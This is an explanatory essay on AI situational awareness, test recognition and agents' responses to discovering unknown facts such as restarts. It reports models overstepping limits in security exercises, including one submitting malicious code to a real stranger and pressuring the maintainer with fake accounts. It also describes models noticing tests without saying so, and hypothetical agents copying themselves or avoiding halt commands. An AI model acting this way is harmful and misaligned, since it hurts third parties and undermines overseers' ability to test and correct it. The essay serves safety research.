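This pattern means that the parcel packer's training data matters more than the number of clues in the warehouse. If it learned from ordinary human writing, it already knows about off switches, as the model in the distance experiment already knew about Paris, and it only needs to connect that knowledge to a few odd gaps in the record. If it has only known shelves and boxes, it is closer to the model that stopped at 1900. It may notice the gaps, and even learn to make them rarer, long before it thinks of a computer with someone standing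 next to it.

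## What do current models work out about their own situation?

Today's language models have been trained on text about off switches, AI companies and safety tests. Situational awareness is the skill of applying such knowledge to oneself, and Ngo and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. A model with a lot of it would know that it runs on physical hardware, what its supervisors are looking for and how people might deploy copies of it. Researchers can test for the skill by watching what a model does, without settling whether the model is conscious of anything.

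### Asking a model about itself

The simplest test is to ask models about their own design and training. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022, with inconclusive results. When Ngo and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4 the same questions, it answered 85% correctly.

Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) covered seven parts of situational awareness. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the dataset's tasks included reporting facts about oneself, recognising text one has written and following instructions that depend on knowing what one is. In one group of questions, models had to judge whether short excerpts came from a test or from real use.

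A high score shows that a model has the facts, but it could have learned that it is a language model the same way it learned the capital of France. The parcel packer could answer every question about restarts and still never connect restarts with the gaps in its own log.

### Telling a test from real work

In 2024, Claude 3 Opus had to find a sentence hidden in a long text. It found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

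Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of AI conversations and tasks from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to classify them. Their main score was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where an AI worked as an agent.

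*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models' judgements about what was a test correlated strongly with people's. The signs that gave tests away included testing vocabulary, a tool for submitting answers and unusually formal wording, all of which a person could spot without deep reasoning.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI.

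These scores partly reflect things other than a model's ability to recognise a test. Every model tended to judge conversations as more like real use if a Claude model had taken part in them, whoever the user was. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind certain coding and office tasks, it almost never said that someone wanted to measure its performance, but it usually said the same tasks came from a test when asked about their origin.

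Asking a model directly whether it is being tested gives a rough upper limit on how well it can spot tests, since a model that can't spot one when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

### Noticing without mentioning it

To find out whether a model notices tests without being asked about them, developers search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

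*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from another Anthropic report. When testers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Yet unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The remarks alone would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

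Researchers could get around this by reading a model's internal activity, but to check such a method they need to know when the model has noticed a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, without saying so in words. They then tried ten probes and two other families of methods on the model's activity before the symbol appeared. None reliably predicted the symbol.

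The symbol followed obvious cues. It appeared on 99.7% of ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 0.2% of runs of a test of whether an AI agent will turn against its employer. It also appeared in 15% of real conversations, although some of those users may have been testing a chatbot.

False alarms matter because real work is much more common than testing. OpenAI has reported that one of its models spoke of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its real work inside the company. Suppose a model with that rate also says this in half of its tests, and does 1,000 real tasks for every test. It will make an average of 7.6 false statements and 0.5 true ones per test, so about 94% of these statements will be false.

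### Clues inside the sandbox

Some agents have worked out more than whether they were in a test. In April 2026, UK AISI staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on their research platform and tried to hide where it was. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the agent still identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is much closer than a quiz to finding the technician behind the warehouse, though an agent built on a language model may already have known that such institutes exist.

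Another case comes from 100 simulated security exercises at AISI, in which an AI played the outside world and made up the results of everything the tested model did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that these results were fabricated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%.

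Every online service in these exercises was simulated, but all the models except Astra described the services as real more often than as simulated. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the code-sharing site GitHub had to be fake. In another, it ran a technical check and declared in capital letters that the site was real.

### A target the model could tell was real

In July 2026, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. UK AISI had asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept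 it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona" planted by the testers. To find out whether this belief caused the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

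With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it went ahead with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 runs in 25. Five of the other six models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, but Opus 5.5 never attacked.

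The model had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers on the subject, it mentioned that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file, so finding one should barely have changed the model's estimate. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on.

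Anthropic found a similar bias in an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access but a misconfigured test connected it to the real internet. Separate copies of the model, shown single pieces of evidence without the task, were much more likely than the model doing the task to read them as signs of a real system. In that incident, though, unambiguous evidence did make the model stop.

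### Having a fact and using it

A fact may not affect a model's behaviour because it never comes up in the model's reasoning. In AISI's replay, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit thought about harming real people. A model may also consider the fact but explain it away, as Mythos 5 did, or accept it and decide that it changes nothing. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

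This makes awareness tests weak predictors of what a model will do. It also complicates the safety argument, which assumes that a planner's choices change when a fact is added to or removed from its model of the world. Mythos 5 attacked equally often whether or not the maintainer was real.

That result does not show that the model was acting out of habit, because a planner pursuing only the hidden data would have no use for the fact either. In AISI's 100 exercises, when Mythos 5 held back from an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles, whereas most newer models said that attacking would be harmful or out of bounds. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have used information about whether an attack would work and largely ignored information about whom it would hurt. A good further test would be to tell it that the attack could no longer lead to the data, which should make a planner stop.

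Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may also have favoured models whose reasoning arrives at whatever conclusion helps them finish the task. If so, a model could lose track of facts about the outside world because ignoring them scored well. Anthropic looked for this in its training records and found examples of biased reasoning. They did not become more common during training, which counts against the simplest version of the idea.

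The Claude model Mythos 5 delivered malicious code in 60% of the simulated exercises, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2% of runs, though when asked afterwards it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time. AISI's researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

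### Making an AI doubt that the world is real

Some AI researchers hope to use a model's uncertainty about its situation to make it act safely. They would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat this several times. When it reached the real world, it might suspect it was in another simulation and behave well in case its makers were still watching.

*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a highly capable AI would recognize that it was in the real world. This is because reality is the first place big enough to explain where the AI and its makers came from, has far more computing power than the AI needs to run, and has simpler basic laws than a game. Even if the AI suspected that physics itself was simulated, it would have no particular reason to think that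 whoever ran the simulation cared how it treated people.

Soares argued more generally in 2022 that the truth gets harder to hide from an AI as it becomes more capable. Each time the AI applies its knowledge in a new way, it may come across another fact that doesn't fit what it has been told. An AI in the game *Minecraft*, for instance, might start to wonder why the signs are in English. Its makers would have to foresee every such question and supply a convincing answer, while the AI got better at asking them. Soares does not call this impossible, but he thinks it would require altering the AI's thoughts directly, and that anyone who understood a mind well enough to do that could build an AI that did not need deceiving.

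Soares would expect both GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 in spotting fabricated results and Li and colleagues' scores for successive models. But an internal Anthropic model about as capable as Mythos 5 is a partial counterexample. It spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided it was looking at a replica of the entire internet, even though Anthropic says most of the evidence it gathered suggested the internet was real. So the sheer size of the real world wasn't enough to convince the model, at least at first. The model eventually realised its mistake and stopped its attack, but in most replays it continued.

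Test designers can also get better at making tests realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), people rated how far models seemed to recognise a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.62 in ordinary tests and 0.26 in more realistic ones. The second figure comes from only three transcripts, so it shows little beyond the approach being worth pursuing. It is also not evidence about the far more capable systems that concern Soares.

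The incidents point to a different problem with the simulation proposal: doubt doesn't always make an AI careful. Newer Claude models that suspected a test of their alignment generally held back. Mythos 5 believed, or at least said, that its targets were simulated, and treated this as permission to attack them. An AI that is unsure whether people are real might behave well in case someone is watching, or behave badly on the assumption that nobody can get hurt.

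### Recognising a test or remembering one

A sceptic could reply that today's models aren't working out very much. They learn from internet text full of exam questions, benchmarks and articles about AI safety tests, so a model can recognise a test because it resembles what it has already seen. The cues that Needham and colleagues found fit this explanation, and so does the symbol that appeared on exam questions but hardly ever in the workplace test.

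Recall can't be the whole explanation, because later training changes how often models use what they know. Li and colleagues mention research in which OpenAI's o3, during training aimed only at its abilities, began to reason about how people test and oversee it. Selection can produce test recognition even without text. Ngo and colleagues describe simple digital organisms that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour while researchers were evaluating them and to resume it afterwards.

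Researchers could separate inference from recall by training two models on the same text, but removing everything about testing AI from one model's copy. They would then give both models two kinds of test, mixed with similar real work. One kind would have the usual signs of a test, such as exam wording. The other would look like ordinary office work but contain faults that no text describes as signs of a test, such as contradictions in an invented company's records.

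Asking the filtered model whether a task was a test would give it the idea it was supposed to lack. Researchers could instead ask both models to predict whether anyone outside would act on the finished work. They would also have to make sure that neither model had ever been rewarded for behaving differently in tests, since it might then have learned the same kind of habit as the digital organisms.

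If models recognize tests mostly by recall, the ordinary model should do well on tests with the usual signs and badly on tests without them, and the filtered model should do badly on both. If models can infer their situation, both models should do well on the faulty records. Removing text about tests would then not stop a capable model from noticing a test.

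## What happens when the agent finds out?

The ignorant planner in the warehouse writes short logs because its model contains no restarts. Suppose a maintenance notice appears in its log folder, giving the restart rates for short and long logs. The planner now makes the same calculation as the informed planner and writes a long log on its next run. Its goal is still to earn points, and it needs no further training. Filtered language models could likewise use facts about biology as soon as someone put those facts in the prompt.

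### Two agents with the same record

A second planner has known about restarts all along, but its developers score each run as if no restart had happened, so it also writes short logs. After it reads the notice, it keeps writing short logs.

Until the notice arrives, a thousand short logs in a row are equally probable from either planner, so they are no evidence about which one the developers have. Someone who had watched the uninformed planner for years might conclude that it was indifferent to restarts, but it had never had any information about them.

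Developers could show the notice to a copy of the planner to test whether they need to keep the original ignorant of it. If the copy still writes short logs, they probably don't. If it switches to long ones, their safety depends on the original never reading anything similar.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists call this kind of ignorance unawareness, and they study it partly because unforeseen events spoil contracts. One of their examples comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city rules might forbid the driveway he wanted. He didn't realize there were rules he didn't know about.

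The usual model of knowledge starts with a list of every possible state of the world. In each state the agent considers some of the states possible, and it knows whatever is true in all of those. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that such a model cannot describe an agent like the ignorant planner. They ask for three things, which we can apply to restarts:

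- An agent unaware of restarts doesn't know that one has happened, and doesn't know that it doesn't know.
- It never knows that restarts are what it is unaware of.
- It is also unaware of its own unawareness of restarts.

Let U be the statement "the packer is unaware of restarts", and suppose it is true. By the last condition, the packer is also unaware of U, so by the first condition, it doesn't know that it doesn't know U. But the second condition rules out knowing U in any state, so "the packer doesn't know U" is true in every state. The standard model treats all statements that are true in every state as the same statement, including "a box is full or it isn't", so the packer fails to know something trivially true.

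Standard models assume that agents know all such trivial truths, so in these models the packer cannot be unaware of anything. If we instead assume only that an agent who knows one thing also knows whatever follows from it, then an agent unaware of a single possibility would know nothing.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to the list of states, which has to be both the modeller's description of the world and the agent's. The developers' list might include a state in which the packer fills a box and someone restarts the computer. The packer's version of that state should mention only the box, and "someone restarts the computer" should be neither true nor false in it. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, generalised the standard model to allow real unawareness among several people at once.

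Being unaware of restarts is also different from being certain that they never happen. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event zero probability would bet everything they own against it. An unaware agent has no opinion about that bet. Developers who train an agent to be sure that nobody restarts it are therefore giving it a false belief about restarts, and the agent needs the concept of a restart to hold that belief.

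### Making room for a new possibility

Bayes' rule moves probability around among possibilities the agent already has, so it cannot introduce a new one. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this. The new possibility takes its probability from the old ones in proportion, which leaves the ratios between the old ones unchanged:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

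Suppose a packer has considered only smooth runs, conveyor jams and shortages of boxes. It then discovers restarts and decides they will spoil 20% of runs.

| Course of the run | Before the discovery | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 60% | 48% |
| Conveyor jam | 30% | 24% |
| Shortage of boxes | 10% | 8% |
| Restart | not considered | 20% |

A jam is still three times as likely as a shortage. If the packer later learned that nobody would restart the computer today, dividing each remaining figure by 0.8, as Bayes' rule requires, would bring back the first column. This explains the rule's name.

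The 20% has to come from outside the theory. Karni and Vierø don't see this as a special weakness, because ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a prior either. They also assume that the agent ranks gambles on familiar outcomes just as it did before, which corresponds to the planner's unchanged goal. As in the warehouse, two actions that once seemed equally good may differ in the new outcomes they can lead to, so the agent may come to prefer one of them strongly.

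An agent can also discover a new link between things it already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the water and the fever, much as the fatalist planner knows about logs and restarts, but they gave no probability to the idea that the water helped spread the fever. Karni and Vierø apply the same proportional rule when an agent discovers such a link.

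The rule doesn't always give sensible answers. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine that your partner claims to be working late, but you see them going into your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your birthday party, which hadn't occurred to you. This should make an affair seem less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although both were among your original possibilities.

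The packer could be in the same position. If it has seen many runs break off halfway and blamed the conveyor, hearing about restarts gives it a better explanation. The odds of a jam relative to a shortage should then fall below three to one.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the agent's awareness grew at the same time as the agent updated in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates these two steps and requires only the first to preserve the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial when only the new idea has prompted it. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos thinks that theorists need to explain how the set of possibilities changes before they can say how to assign probabilities to those possibilities.

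This dispute matters for predicting what an agent will do after a discovery. The planner got all the numbers it needed from the maintenance notice. With a vaguer clue, such as a log that stops mid-sentence, the agent would have to decide how likely restarts are and which of its other beliefs to revise, and its earlier beliefs may not settle either question.

### Suspecting that something is missing

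So far the packer has either known about restarts or had no idea that anything was missing. It could also suspect that its model leaves something out without knowing what. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) represents this suspicion by adding a "none of the above" outcome with its own probability and utility.

They illustrate it with an established medicine and a new one that did better in trials but might have unknown side effects. To put invented numbers on this, let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and let the old medicine succeed 60% of the time and the new one 70%. A patient who considers only success and failure takes the new one. Another patient sees a 10% chance that the new medicine will do something nobody has listed, and values that at −2. For this patient the new medicine is worth

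0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.43

and the old one 0.6. The second patient avoids the new medicine without having any particular side effect in mind. Someone who found the unknown exciting, and valued it at 1, would get 0.73 and take the new one. Awareness of one's ignorance can therefore make an agent bolder as well as more careful.

A discovery may also change how strongly the agent suspects that there is more it doesn't know about. Karni and Vierø note that each newly mapped region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had thought to ask. A packer that learns about restarts might conclude that they were the only thing it was missing, or that if technicians exist, there is probably much more it doesn't know about.

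Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, ask what such an agent should do. In their example, someone must approve or reject a project that may have a hazard they haven't considered, and can pay for a study first. In a warehouse version, a new packing routine gains 10 points, but in 20% of cases it overheats the real computer and loses 90. A trial would lose 2 points and reveal the problem, but the packer knows nothing about overheating.

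| Policy | Packer's own estimate | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| Use the routine at once | 10 | −10 |
| Try it out, and drop it after any surprise | 8 | 6 |
| Never use new routines | 0 | 0 |

Under the packer's own model, the trial wastes 2 points. Grant and Quiggin show more generally that, judged by the agent's own model, caution about unknown hazards can never beat maximising expected score. The reason for caution has to come from experience. An agent that has often met nasty surprises can infer that more will come. The ignorant planner already has such evidence, because it expects 100 points a run but averages 90.

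They also warn against too much caution. A rule that excludes every plan open to unpleasant surprises would also exclude the trial, because the agent loses 2 points and gains nothing if the trial turns up a hazard. Their preferred rule allows a risky plan if the agent can add a way out with a limited loss that is known in advance.

### Caution without a target

An agent may not need to know about a dependence before it can act on it. Suppose the packer can save its work after every parcel. Saving lowers its score by 1 point a run, but a restart then loses it only 10 points instead of 50. A packer that has never heard of restarts might still save if it suspects its runs can go wrong, and its real average would rise from 90 to 97.

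The protection is general, though. Suspicion alone gives the packer no reason to think a long log would help, and the packer couldn't compose a message to win over the technician. An agent needs to know about a particular dependence to target it, but it can prepare for trouble with very little knowledge. The safety argument is therefore stronger against plans to stop people from intervening than against precautions that happen to make their interventions less effective.

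Some precautions would help the people in charge. Once the packer saves its work, a restart sets it back so little that it isn't worth preventing. If the packer then reads the maintenance notice, it will predict 97 points with a short log and 96.5 with a long one, and keep writing short logs. An agent that avoids irreversible steps also gives people time to notice a mistake, and one that knows its model is incomplete has a reason to listen to them.

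Other precautions would make the agent harder for people to control. It might keep spare computing time in reserve, or leave copies of its program wherever it can write files, in case something goes wrong. People who later tried to stop it would have to find every copy. It might also treat an unfamiliar command to halt as a surprise to avoid.

Much depends on which option the agent regards as safe. Grant and Quiggin's rule requires at least one option with no surprises, because otherwise it might forbid everything. More caution makes the packer easier to correct if its safe option is to stop and wait for instructions, but harder to correct if its safe option is to carry on with the usual routine. Developers could try to choose in advance which option the agent regards as safe.

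Gathering information also creates a problem for anyone relying on the agent's ignorance. A packer that investigates why its scores fall short may well discover restarts, and if it does, the premise that the dependence stays missing no longer holds.

### When the goal no longer fits the model

The planner that read the notice kept its goal because points meant the same thing before and after. A bigger discovery might make it unclear what the goal means. Suppose the packer, whose goal is to put parcels on shelves, learns that its shelves and parcels are patterns in a computer's memory. Does writing the pattern for a full shelf directly into memory count as filling the shelf?

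An agent's ontology is its list of the kinds of things that exist and how they behave. When an agent replaces its ontology, its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. In its example, an agent that has learned classical physics must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its instruction now refers to.

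He tested a remedy on a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc looks for a translation φ that gives, for each new position, the probability that it corresponds to each old one. A good translation lets each model predict what the other predicts, both about movement and about what the agent sees. The value of a new position s is then its average value under the old goal:

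U_new(s) = Σ φ(old position | s) × U_old(old position)

The best translation from ten computer searches matched each end of the corridor to itself and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. Other goals translate less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give full value to the new second position and about half to the middle one.

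De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, because the agent's senses stay the same when its theories change. He rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for what people want, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

So an agent's behaviour can change after a discovery even if the discovery doesn't reveal a better way to pursue its old goal. In the warehouse, the developers would need to know how the packer will reinterpret "shelf" as well as how it will respond to restarts.

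### Indifference after the discovery

Scoring each run as if no restart had happened is meant to give the agent nothing to gain from preventing restarts, whatever it learns. A known problem is that the agent also has nothing to gain from keeping restarts possible, so it may let the restart mechanism break or build helper programs that lack one.

An agent's indifference also has to refer to something in its model. Suppose the developers define a restart as an interruption of the program on one particular machine. If the packer later runs as twenty copies on different machines, it will have to decide whether pausing three of them counts as a restart. An agent that interprets "restart" too narrowly would be indifferent to the event its developers described but still have a reason to prevent the one they now want to carry out.
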